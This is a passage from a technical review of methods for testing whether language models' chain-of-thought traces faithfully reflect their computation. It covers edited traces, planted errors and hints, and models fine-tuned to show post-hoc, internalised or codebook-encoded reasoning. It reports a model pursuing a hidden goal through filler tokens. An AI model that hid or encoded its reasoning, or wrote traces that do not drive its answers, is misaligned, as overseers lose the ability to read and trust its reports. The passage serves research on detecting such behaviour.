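The earlier version reports each task separately, and some of the losses were large. On fact-checking, Filler Tokens fell from 0.824 with synthetic explanations to 0.475 with Qwen's own. Those scores used the unsigned formula and may not carry over to the published version, but they are a reason not to assume that the two kinds of text are interchangeable. The cause of the losses is also hard to identify. On analogies and object counting, Qwen's own explanations often did not mention the edit. If neither explanation in a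 pair mentions the fact that separates the two copies, there is no basis for calling only one of them faithful, and a score near 0.5 is uninformative about the metric.

This test only works for metrics that can take an explanation from outside and return a score for that one case. Counterfactual Edits changes the input and examines how the model's explanation changes, so it needs the model to write a new explanation each time and can't use the matched pair. The earlier version reported a diagnosticity of 0.000 for this metric on every task, and the published version leaves it out. Hint verbalisation has the same problem, because the experimenter adds a hint and reads the new trace that the model writes. Step-removal scores can't be tested this way either, because the labels apply to whole explanations and not to single steps.

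The pairs also contain only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which an explanation names the wrong fact. None of the four tasks includes cases where a model reaches its answer by guessing what the user wants to hear and then writes a sound argument for it.

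## Tasks where the effect of an edit can be computed exactly

Most of Zaman and Srivastava's edits leave the correct answer unchanged. A researcher can instead make an edit that should change the answer, in a task simple enough for a program to compute the new one. Such tasks consist of explicit steps that each depend on earlier values. After the researcher changes one value, the program recomputes everything that depends on it. This gives the counterfactual answer, the one that would follow if the model used the edited value.

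Suppose the task is to find c, where

a = 4 + 3, b = a × 2, c = b − 5.

The prompt also contains a cue, which is a note that someone else's answer was 9. The steps give 7, 14 and 9, so the cue is correct, and a model that copies it gives the same answer as one that does the arithmetic. The researcher then changes the first line to a = 10 and leaves the cue unchanged. The steps now give 10, 20 and 15.

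| | Original task | Task with a = 10 | Original task, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Model that recomputes | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Model that copies the cue | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The reworded task is a placebo control, which checks that an answer changes because a value changed and not just because the text did. A model can also use the edited value but make a mistake in the last step and answer 14. It would then get the same pass-or-fail score as the model that copied the cue, so recording the answers themselves is useful.

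The adding-mistakes metric has no such target. In Lanham and colleagues' Huhulian example, the model may have chosen 4.67% because it followed the planted error as far as it could, or because the error disrupted its reasoning. A researcher could have distinguished these explanations by computing the answer that follows from the error in advance and offering it as a choice.

In an early use of such edits, *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaced intermediate values in a trace with random ones. The later steps and the answer changed much as they would in a program. Removing the words around the values did not lower performance.

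### Editing a structure the model has filled in

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested models that fill in a rubric, checklist or similar structure before they decide. Developers like this arrangement because a person can inspect and correct the structure. For example, a teacher who changes one entry in a rubric expects the grade to change with it.

The researchers chose four tasks in which a fixed rule, C, turns the structure into the decision. In RiceChem, a chemistry grading task, the grade is the number of rubric entries marked true. One model marked seven of eight entries true and gave a grade of 7. After the researchers changed one of those entries to false, it correctly gave a 6. In CRUXEval, the model writes out the variables of a short Python function line by line, then predicts its output. One function adds 1 to x and doubles the result, so for x = 3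 the trace has y = 4 and the output is 8. If an edit changes y to 7, the output should be 14. In AVeriTeC, a fact-checking task, the answers to a few yes-or-no questions determine the verdict on a claim. In TabFact, the model writes a query that tests a statement against a table.

Call the model's own structure m and its decision y. The researchers replace m with an edited version, m′, as if the model had written it, and the model completes only the new decision, y′. The original input stays in the prompt throughout. There are two measures of faithfulness:

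F_ID = share of items where C(m) = y

F_Strong = share of items where C(m) = y and C(m′) = y′

F_ID measures whether the decision agrees with the structure before any intervention, and F_Strong measures whether it agrees both before and after one. Suppose 80 of 100 grades match their rubrics, and 50 of those 80 also change correctly after an edit. F_ID is then 0.80, F_Strong is 0.50 and the gap is 0.30. A model that derives the rubric and the grade separately from the student's answer could get a high F_ID, but its grade would not change in response to an edited rubric.

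Somov and colleagues tested twelve open models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families. They turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. These are averages over the twelve models, and rounding accounts for the small mismatches:

| Task | Edited structure | Agreement before edit (F_ID) | Agreement after edit | Agreement both times (F_Strong) | Gap |
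|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | rubric | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | checklist | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact | query | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval | program trace | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The gap can be misleading when F_ID is low, because there is little agreement to lose. One small Llama model had a gap of zero on TabFact because its verdicts never agreed with its queries. As a share of F_ID, the average loss is about 25% on TabFact, 28% on RiceChem, and 51% on CRUXEval.

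The largest models had the most trouble with CRUXEval. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 0.26 to 0.13, while the 235-billion-parameter one fell from 0.74 to 0.16. This is probably because a model that is good at code can work out the output from the function, which is still in the prompt. AVeriTeC offers a similar shortcut. Models averaged 82% accuracy there without a checklist and 59% when they had to write one. On RiceChem, accuracy was 27% without the rubric and 28% with it, and the larger models had some of the smallest gaps, down to 0.06 for Llama 3.1 70B.

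It's debatable whether a model should follow some of these edits. For example, if x = 3 and the code sets y to x + 1, a trace edited to have y = 7 contradicts the code. A model that answers 8 has given the function's true output, but the test counts it as a failure. This is a fair result for a test of whether people can steer the model by editing its trace, but it is weaker evidence about whether the unedited trace reflected the model's computation.

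The models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that repaired one, and Somov and colleagues conclude that disrupting an answer is easier than correcting it. But they could repair a structure only where the model had got it wrong. Those items are probably harder than the ones where they introduced errors, which may explain some of the difference.

### Computing the decision outside the model

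A model might also fail because it can't apply the rule. To test this, Somov and colleagues had eight of the models pass the structure to a program that computed the decision. The gap fell below 0.03 in most cases. They take this as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was difficulty with the final computation. That is plausible for AVeriTeC, where the model is instructed to base its verdict on the checklist but isn't told exactly how to combine the answers.

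The result would be the same if the models had previously been ignoring the structure. The program receives only what the model passes to it, so the model can no longer answer from the original input, and copying the structure is enough to succeed. The researchers prefer this explanation for CRUXEval. The experiment shows that most of the models can read and copy an edited structure, but not why they failed to act on one before.

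Stronger instructions had mixed effects. When the prompt warned that someone might have altered the structure and told the model to treat the structure as the final authority, F_Strong for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC. The researchers also trained the model on pairs of responses, one that followed the edit and one that ignored it. This raised F_Strong to 0.73 on RiceChem. On AVeriTeC, F_ID rose from 0.72 to 0.93, but F_Strong fell from 0.31 to 0.29. A model can therefore become much more consistent with its checklists without becoming more responsive to them, so F_ID alone is a poor reference for validating other metrics.

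### Scoring only the correct answers

Researchers sometimes test faithfulness only on questions the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out how this choice changes the result. They generated arithmetic tasks like the one above, circuits of logic gates, and graphs in which the model must decide whether one node can be reached from another. Because a program can compute the answer to every edited task, they could also score faithfulness on the questions the model answered incorrectly.

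Each model received the original task, the edited task and a placebo in separate runs, and wrote a new trace each time. The edit replaced a line of calculation in the task itself with a fixed value, such as "S3 = 12 (given)". Let C be 1 if the model answers the original task correctly and 0 otherwise. Let A be 1 if it gives the correct new answer to the edited task and 0 otherwise. Pan and Pan call giving this new answer compliance.

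Compliance over all items is E[A], the average of A. To get compliance over the correctly answered items, count the items where both A and C are 1 and divide by the number where C is 1, which gives E[AC]/E[C]. The difference between the two is

E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

The last step uses the definition of covariance and the fact that the average of a 0-or-1 variable is the probability that it equals 1. The identity needs no assumptions about how the model works. If A and C are uncorrelated, the filter does not change measured faithfulness. If models tend to comply on the same items they answer correctly, the filter makes them look more faithful.

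Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 tasks correctly and complies on 80% of those, but on only 50% of the other 40. That is 48 + 20 = 68 compliant items, so compliance is 68% overall and 80% after filtering, a gap of 12 points. The formula agrees:

Cov(A, C) = 0.48 − 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.072, and 0.072 / 0.60 = 0.12.

A quicker way to get the same number is to multiply the share of items that the filter removes by the difference in compliance between the two groups, which gives 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. The gap is therefore largest when a model gets many answers wrong and behaves very differently on those items.

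In the largest experiment, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 attempted 1,000 arithmetic tasks:

| | Edited task right | Edited task wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original task right | 299 | 216 |
| Original task wrong | 208 | 277 |

The model's compliance was 50.7% over all tasks and 58.1% over the 515 tasks it had answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). Three other models had gaps of 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, of which the last two were not statistically significant. Two more models answered every original task correctly, so their gap was zero by definition.

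### Where the gap comes from

Easier tasks could explain part of it, since a model is more likely to get both versions of an easy task right. Pan and Pan grouped the tasks by the number of operations that an edit could target. GLM-5.3 answered 75% of the original tasks with one such operation correctly and complied on 92% of them. With eight operations, the figures were 36% and 41%. For any grouping D, the covariance splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them:

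Cov(A, C) = Cov(E[A | D], E[C | D]) + E[Cov(A, C | D)].

Differences between the groups account for 42.8% of the gap, or 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from 26.8% to 69.1%. When the researchers instead grouped the same results by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the share was 26.6%. Neither figure shows that difficulty caused that part of the gap, and most of the gap remains unexplained.

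The results on tasks with eleven operations show a weakness in the measure. GLM-5.3 answered only 30% of the originals correctly but complied on 55% of the edited versions. Replacing a calculation with a fixed value may have made these tasks easier, because the model no longer had to do the work leading up to that value. Compliance here means correctly solving a slightly different problem in a fresh run, so it depends on arithmetic skill as well as on how the model uses its reasoning. It does not directly test whether any particular trace was faithful.

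Skill can't be the whole explanation, though. The two models with perfect accuracy complied on only 12 of 20 and 9 of 17 edited tasks. The samples are small, but models that made no errors on the original tasks are unlikely to have failed so often through careless arithmetic. They may have copied a cue that the edit left unchanged, or misread the replaced line.

The evidence for the gap comes only from the arithmetic tasks. GLM-5.3 answered 99.5% of the logic circuits correctly, which left almost nothing for the filter to remove. Pan and Pan excluded the graph tasks because only 3 of 20 responses to the edited versions were readable.

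Restricting a test to correct answers can also hide informative cases. In a separate probe, the prompt told DeepSeek's v4-pro to rely on a stated value that was wrong, and the model did so in all 12 cases. In one of them, it derived the correct value in its trace but still answered with the stated value. The calculation clearly did not determine the answer, but the restricted test would discard this case because the answer was wrong.

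In theory, the filter can reverse the ranking of two models. Pan and Pan construct an example in which filtering raises one model's compliance from 45% to 50% and lowers another's from 70% to 31%. But the example uses extreme parameters, under which the second model would answer only about 2.5% of the questions correctly, mostly on items where it did not use its reasoning. Reversals are rare with less extreme parameters.

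It is unclear how much of the published literature has this problem. Pan and Pan examined 18 papers, but they chose them for comparison, not as a representative sample. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses only correct responses in its search for shortcuts in Putnam competition problems, but all retained question pairs in another analysis. Bogdan and colleagues used only correct traces for one benchmark and a balanced set of correct and incorrect traces for another. Other papers select on different grounds, such as whether a hint changed the answer, or include correct and incorrect traces that people had labelled. Lanham and colleagues scored all the traces they collected.

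Restricting the sample is sometimes appropriate. For example, a study of invalid shortcuts to correct answers has to exclude incorrect answers. Its results then apply only to correct answers, and a comparison between models with different accuracies may partly reflect which answers were excluded.

### Edits that the model corrects

A model may fail to follow an edit because it notices the error and fixes it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models and let the models continue. In one case, the trace carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but the model's final answer was the correct $18.

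On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family recovered from the error silently in 55% to 78% of cases and openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B recovered openly in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and silently in 20.1%. On a harder set, it recovered openly in 81.9% and silently in 10.8%.

A test that checks only whether the answer followed the edit would count all of these recoveries as failures, even though a trace with an explicit correction may be entirely faithful. The $18 answer is different because the trace leads to $20, so something outside the trace must have produced the correction.

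A silent correction does not show that the model ignored its trace, because a model can evidently take most of its information from a trace while correcting one number in it. When Phan and colleagues hid the question, so that the model had only the corrupted trace to work from, silent corrections still occurred. They also occurred on newly written problems that the models could not have memorised.

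Such corrections seem to be rare when nobody plants an error. In ordinary runs, the same four models gave a right answer after a wrong conclusion in the trace in at most 1.9% of cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes a search for silently corrected mistakes, which it calls restoration errors. The only ones found were probably due to test questions in the training data. The high rates in the planted-error experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary traces are unfaithful.

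Open and silent recoveries also respond differently to the same conditions. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports experiments that varied the size of the error, how strongly the model should expect one, and how much evidence for the correct value came earlier in the text. Conditions that made open recoveries more common made silent ones less common, and vice versa, so a single recovery rate can hide both changes.

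von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of edit to the traces of nine reasoning models, including false facts, wrong steps and unrelated text from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after an expression of doubt such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Adding the word "Wait" after an edit generally made recovery somewhat more likely. The researchers had kept only problems that all the models could solve, which suits a study of recovery but would be a problem in an estimate of faithfulness.

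Paraphrasing, which should have been harmless, caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. Sentences expressing doubt normally make up about 15% of a trace, but the paraphrased text had about half as many, and the models continued in the same confident style. So when an answer changes under the paraphrasing metric, the cause may be the loss of phrases that prompt the model to check its work.

### Separating open correction from silent reversal

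Scoring can depend on whether the model explains a change of position. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted flawed reasoning that argued for a different conclusion from the model's own. They counted a change of position as unfaithful unless the text identified what was wrong with the earlier reasoning.

The rule's second condition requires the planted reasoning to change the conclusion of either the new trace or the answer. A model that openly rejects the flaw and returns to its original conclusion fails this condition as written, because neither has changed. It therefore counts as unfaithful overall, even though it meets the consistency condition. As a result, the rule only partly separates open correction from silent reversal.

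Across twelve models, Han and colleagues rated 70% of legal cases as faithful, but 28% of maths problems and 24% of programming problems. They suggest that a model must correct an error before it can finish a maths or programming problem, which makes silent corrections more likely, while a legal argument can start from several defensible positions. Unfortunately, maths and code are also where researchers can most easily compute an exact counterfactual answer.

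*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that inserts a step into a model's reasoning and scores cases where the model follows the step separately from cases where it explicitly corrects it. The model's later reasoning was consistent with its response more often when it corrected the step than when it followed it. Following an inserted step influenced the conclusion more early in the trace, while explicit corrections worked better near the end.

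A model could also detect that somebody had tampered with its trace and change its behaviour as a result. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found little sign of this in four open reasoning models. The models detected changes only slightly more often than chance when the prompt warned of them, and no more often than chance without a warning. They often missed even the removal of the second half of a trace. But a model can correct a wrong sum without detecting tampering, so these results do not rule out self-correction.

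Most of these experiments require access to the trace, which developers of closed models generally don't allow. Han and colleagues instead supplied the flawed reasoning in a conversation, but the models often treated it as something the user had written. Pan and Pan could test commercial models because they edited the task, but their method doesn't test a particular trace. Copying internal states from one run to another avoids planting a visible error, but it also requires an open model.

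### Tasks that do not need the trace

A simpler possibility on a short task is that the model has computed the answer before it writes anything. The AISI results suggest that this now also happens on some quite long problems. An edit to the trace would then leave the answer unchanged even if the model had not detected an error. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that the trace might still be faithful in this case.

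The obvious control is to measure accuracy without the trace. Somov and colleagues report accuracy without the intermediate structure for three of their tasks, but not for CRUXEval, where they most suspect that the models bypass it. Hiding the original question, as Phan and colleagues did, is a stronger control because the model can no longer answer directly from the question. But it also changes the task, and the model may rely on its trace only because the question is hidden.

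## Models trained or built to have a known mechanism

An exact counterfactual answer shows how a model would respond if it used its trace, but researchers still have to infer the mechanism from the model's actual response. They can avoid some of that inference by controlling the model instead of the task. They build or train a model to reach its answers in a particular way, then check whether a metric detects that mechanism. Zaman and Srivastava's edits control how a model uses single facts, while the experiments below try to control the whole process from question to answer.

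### Planted shortcuts and compiled programs

Researchers used this approach on text classifiers before they applied it to reasoning traces. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues tested word-scoring attribution methods like those Chan and colleagues compared. They inserted made-up tokens that determined the label into film reviews and other texts. In the simplest version, any text with "#0" had the label 0 and any text with "#1" had the label 1. They added one example with an inserted token to the training data for every five ordinary ones.

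Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the shortcut tokens. On a test set where only these tokens predicted the label, the classifiers scored at least 99.7%, while classifiers trained without the shortcut scored 50%, so a good attribution method should rank the tokens first. One popular method did so every time for an LSTM, an older type of network, but only 29% of the time for BERT on the same short reviews. For the LSTM, the method's precision on longer reviews fell from 100% to 35% when the label depended on two tokens together.

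These experiments guarantee which words matter, but not what the network does with them. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) also specified the computation, using Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes the share of letters so far that are x, so for "xacx" it gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. One layer marks each x, a later layer averages the marks, and researchers know where the network stores each value.

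Compiled models can't write ordinary language, however, and Lindner and colleagues describe tests on them as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They also found that training can easily change a known mechanism. They compressed a compiled sorting model by training it to work in fewer dimensions while matching the original's output at every layer. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between the two models' layer outputs was only about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. It represented where each item should go differently, so the compiler's description was no longer exact, though this couldn't be detected from the model's answers.

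### A transformer that can skip its own reasoning

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, applied the approach to written reasoning. They trained small transformers from scratch on two million arithmetic chains such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The first expression is the prompt, e₁, the second is the reasoning step, e₂, and the last number is the answer, e₃. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. In general, a chain has the form a × b − c → d − c → o.

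The researchers then added noise to the training data. With probability ε₁ they replaced a or b with a random number, and with probability ε₂ they replaced d. They left the answer unchanged. A noisy chain might read 2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19 → 96. Here the answer follows from the prompt, but the intermediate step would give 21.

Let f₁ be the rule that turns a prompt into the correct step, and f₂ the rule that turns a step into its answer. The correct answer to a prompt e₁ is then f(e₁) = f₂(f₁(e₁)). Under the consistency-based definition, a model is faithful if it writes both the correct step and the correct answer for every prompt.

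The intervention-based definition concerns what happens when someone changes the step. Write f̂₂(e₁, e₂) for the answer the model gives after a particular prompt and step. There are two extreme cases:

stepwise reasoning: f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂) for every e₁ and e₂

skip-step reasoning: f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f(e₁) for every e₁ and e₂

A model is faithful under this definition if it reasons stepwise and writes the correct step for every prompt. Stepwise reasoning also meets the causal condition from *CASE*.

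Now suppose that a model writes the correct step, so that e₂ = f₁(e₁). Then

f₂(e₂) = f₂(f₁(e₁)) = f(e₁),

and a stepwise model gives the same answer as a skip-step model. Both write 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, and nobody can tell from the text which one wrote it. If a researcher changes the step to 40 − 19, the stepwise model answers 21 and the skip-step model still answers 96. The skip-step model's reasoning is correct and consistent with its answer, but causally idle.

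Training on clean chains can't separate the two models either, because every clean chain satisfies e₂ = f₁(e₁), so both ways of reasoning fit the data perfectly.

### When each kind of reasoning emerges

To see whether a model had learned stepwise or skip-step reasoning, the researchers replaced d with a random number and recorded how often the model's top answer stayed the same. This rate is near 0 for stepwise reasoning and 1 for skip-step reasoning. They also measured how often the model reached the right answer after writing a wrong step.

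Models trained without noise learned to reason stepwise, even though skipping the step would have worked equally well. Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute this to a bias towards simple rules, since d − c takes one operation and a × b − c takes two. When they added a third operation to the prompt, it took more noise in the step to make models skip it. Swapping the order of the two expressions made little difference, because models still relied on the simpler one.

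As noise in the step increased, both measures stayed near 0 up to a threshold and then rose sharply. The threshold depended on the noise in the prompt. For example, with noise of ε₁ = 0.01 in the prompt and ε₂ = 0.1 in the step, a model that relies on the step can be right about 90% of the time, and one that relies on the prompt about 99%. When the prompt and step disagree, the error is about 11 times as likely to be in the step (0.1 × 0.99 versus 0.01 × 0.9).

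A model trained at these noise levels changed how it reasoned during training. It learned the format within 1,000 training steps, then reasoned stepwise with about 90% accuracy. It then entered a mixed phase, where it spread its probability almost evenly over all possible answers whenever the prompt and step disagreed. It ended up with skip-step reasoning, at about 99% accuracy. When both noise levels were 0.1, the model stayed in the mixed phase. When the prompt noise was 0.1 and ε₂ was 0.01, it ended up with stepwise reasoning.

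The researchers interpret the mixed phase as implicit self-verification, because the model behaves as if it compares two results. The accompanying rise in uncertainty disappeared when they used five layers instead of three, but returned when they made the five-layer model's task harder by raising the modulus to 113.

A more serious problem for reference labels is that the training recipe did not determine the outcome. Training sets drawn from the same distribution with different random seeds led to different transition times and even different final phases. Researchers therefore have to test each trained model to label it. The test here is an intervention on the trace, so the labels can't independently validate intervention metrics.

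The labels are better suited to testing consistency checks. In these experiments, the consistency-based measure rose along with the intervention-based one, but probably because the researchers generated the chains by sampling at random from the model's predictions. A model trained on noisy steps therefore sometimes wrote a wrong step, and a skip-step model still answered correctly, so its answer was inconsistent with its chain. If it had always written its most probable step, which would normally be the correct one, its chains would have looked consistent.

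Another experiment shows that interventions can also mislead. The researchers changed the format to (a − b) × c → d × c → o, modulo 38, and examined questions where c was 0, 2 or 19. They treated these values as shortcuts because the answer is often 0 whatever the step contains. Changing the step had less effect on these questions, which they took as evidence of skipping. But when c is 0, changing d can't change the answer, even in a perfectly stepwise model. Such a model would keep its answer after about 52% of random replacements of d on the shortcut questions, compared with about 8% on all questions, so part of the difference comes from the arithmetic rather than from how the model reasons.

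### Language models fine-tuned to show a defect

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained defects into OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. The model had to calculate dates, find the largest island of 1s in a grid, or count the swaps needed to make a binary string alternate. The researchers chose these tasks because another small model solved fewer than 20% of the problems without a trace and more than 90% with one. They used 5,000 training examples per task for each defect:

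- For *post-hoc reasoning*, the prompt stated the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it.
- For *internalised reasoning*, the trace discussed an unrelated task before giving the correct answer. A question about islands, for example, came with reasoning about binary strings.
- For *encoded reasoning*, a codebook replaced numbers and key words. In the island task, "1" became "minnow" and "island" became "reef".

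They also trained a healthy comparison model on ordinary traces.

Their three metrics compare the probability of the model's answer after its original trace, p, with the probability after a change, p′. Necessity removes the trace, and Substantivity replaces it with irrelevant reasoning of the same length. Both use the formula

(log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′).

Paraphrasability rewords the trace and reverses the sign, so a negative score means that the rewording made the answer less likely. All three scores lie between −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues expected this pattern:

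| Model | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | positive | near 0 | positive |
| Encoded | positive | negative | positive |
| Internalised | positive | near 0 | near 0 |
| Post-hoc | near 0 | no prediction | no prediction |

The formula is very sensitive to small drops when the model starts almost certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 0.83, nearly as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.1, which scores 0.91. A fall from 0.50 to 0.25 scores only 0.33.

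As training went on, each defect moved the metric meant to detect it in the expected direction. Some of the other scores did not fit the pattern, and on the island task the paraphrasing signal faded later in training. The signal was also small, with the encoded model's average score between −0.020 and −0.048 across three ways of paraphrasing, and standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.059. The paraphrasing metric may separate two large groups of traces, but it would be unreliable for a single trace.

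The prompts made some of these results almost inevitable. When the researchers removed the post-hoc model's trace, they left the correct answer in its prompt. Any model that can copy a number would still give that answer, so its Necessity score would be near 0 with or without special training. Substantivity replaces the internalised model's irrelevant trace with another irrelevant one, which should change little however the model reaches its answer.

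A low Substantivity score doesn't show that the internalised model is reasoning. The metric uses the model's answer whether or not it is correct, so a model that guesses would get a similar score. Guessing is a real possibility, because Liu and colleagues found it hard to keep the internalised and encoded models accurate. The encoded model is a fairer test, since its prompt contains the codebook but not the answer.

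In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training the mechanism into the weights and leaving it out of the prompt. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten attributes. Each copy learned a decision tree that used one to four of the attributes. A third of the copies learned to add an explanation naming the correct attributes, a third learned to name only irrelevant ones, and a third learned to give no explanation. The researchers kept only copies that made the right decision in more than 95% of validation cases.

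This accuracy is good evidence that the irrelevant attributes have little influence on a copy's decisions, so an explanation that names only those attributes is unfaithful. The accuracy doesn't prove that the copy computes its decisions as a tree, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim that it does. The explanations come after the decision, so they are not reasoning traces in the strict sense.

The researchers showed another language model ten of a copy's decisions and asked it to predict more. Including the copy's explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions from 73.0% to 81.8% when the explanations were faithful. Unfaithful explanations changed accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1%, which is within the margin of error. This procedure resembles Simulatability, a metric that almost always produced ties in Zaman and Srivastava's test. The idea behind that metric may work better when the simulator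 sees several explanations and has to predict new cases, because it then has to work out a general rule.

*Pando* was designed mainly to compare methods that examine a model's internals. Gradient-based attribution, which estimates how strongly each attribute affects the decision, improved the predictions by about 3 to 5 percentage points, whichever kind of explanation the copy had learned. The other methods made little difference.

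### Whether the training worked

Training can produce text that looks like the intended defect without producing the mechanism. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to reason better while writing meaningless filler tokens. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3-235B came to write certain filler much more often than other filler, but the benefit of the filler did not last at test time. Supervised fine-tuning did not transfer the benefit either. Someone who saw only the filler and the answers could easily have labelled this model as reasoning internally.

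The two checks that Bastings and colleagues used on classifiers would help here. When both models are given the same irrelevant trace, the internalised model should stay accurate and the healthy model should fail. If both fail, training hasn't taught the internalised model to reason internally, and if both succeed, the task didn't need a trace.

### Signs that the training leaves behind

Even when training installs the right mechanism, it can change the model in other ways that a metric might detect instead. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports on 33 models trained to have unusual properties, such as false beliefs about baking. The average difference between a trained model's activations and the original's, measured on the first few words of unrelated text, often revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent with this information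 was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only question the models.

The damage can also show in the text. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models that gave no explanations. Their chat quality was 86% of the original model's. The naturalness of their reasoning on school maths problems was only 47%, based on how easily a language model could tell it from the original's. Training the models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead of single correct ones reversed much of this damage.

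If researchers compare an unfaithful fine-tuned model with a faithful model that hasn't been fine-tuned, a metric could get a high AUROC just by detecting the fine-tuning. To prevent this, they can give the faithful model the same kind of training, as Liu and colleagues did with their healthy model and Zhong and colleagues did with their faithful explanations. Signs specific to the defect would still remain. For example, a word search for "minnow" would identify many of the encoded traces in the island task without measuring faithfulness. Post-hoc traces are harder to recognise. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), where researchers instructed models to justify a given answer, surface features gave partial clues in only two of seven models.

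There is no agreed way to make the training less conspicuous. *Narrow Finetuning* found that adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the signs in the activations, though it sometimes weakened the intended behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data by default, because some models trained that way had lower chat quality and less natural reasoning. They recommend averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

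W = (1 − q)W₀ + qWₜ,

where W₀ is the original model and Wₜ the fine-tuned one. A lower q makes the model more like the original, but it can also weaken the defect. For a faithfulness metric this creates a labelling problem, because a model with a weakened defect may rely on its trace for some questions and not for others.

### Resemblance to defects that arise naturally

Models that behave alike can give very different test results. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but methods for reading the models' internals still varied widely in how well they found the habits. The habits were often harder to find when the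 researchers mixed them into the model's normal post-training data, which is closer to how a habit might arise by accident. They were generally harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's responses.

Szablewski and colleagues tested interpretability tools on habits, not faithfulness metrics on reasoning. But a metric that depends on activations or answer probabilities could be just as sensitive to the training method. A high AUROC on models trained with one method is therefore weak evidence that the metric works on models trained with another, and even weaker evidence that it detects unfaithfulness nobody trained for.

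Some natural cases may not exist in the small models that researchers can easily train. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could use filler tokens to pursue a simple hidden goal alongside its main task, without special training. The skip-step transformers come closer to a naturally arising defect in one respect, because nobody trained them to ignore their reasoning. They learned to do so because the prompt was a more reliable guide to the answer. But their traces contain only one step of arithmetic, and Wang, Alazali and Zhong did not study reinforcement learning, which developers now commonly use to train reasoning models.

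## Planted hints

Fine-tuning a defect into a model can leave other signs, which a metric may detect instead of the defect. A hint in the prompt doesn't change the weights, and researchers can use one to plant a cause for an answer in any model they can prompt, including commercial ones.

To measure hint verbalisation, researchers ask a model each question twice, once without a hint and once with one. Suppose the model answers A without a hint, but C when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. This is a hint-induced flip, and the trace from the hinted run counts as faithful if it mentions the professor. If 200 of 1,000 answers flip and 60 of those traces mention the hint, the model's faithfulness rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%, because the 800 questions without a flip are excluded.

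### From biased examples to six kinds of hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the original 2023 experiments, in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts. For example, they put the answers to worked examples in a regular position or attributed an answer to an authority. These features shifted models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the traces rarely mentioned the features.

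In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the method to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six hints with questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication carried out by an automated research system from Redwood Research under human direction, gives the wording of each. Here X is the hinted option:

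| Hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user thinks the answer is X but is curious what the model thinks |
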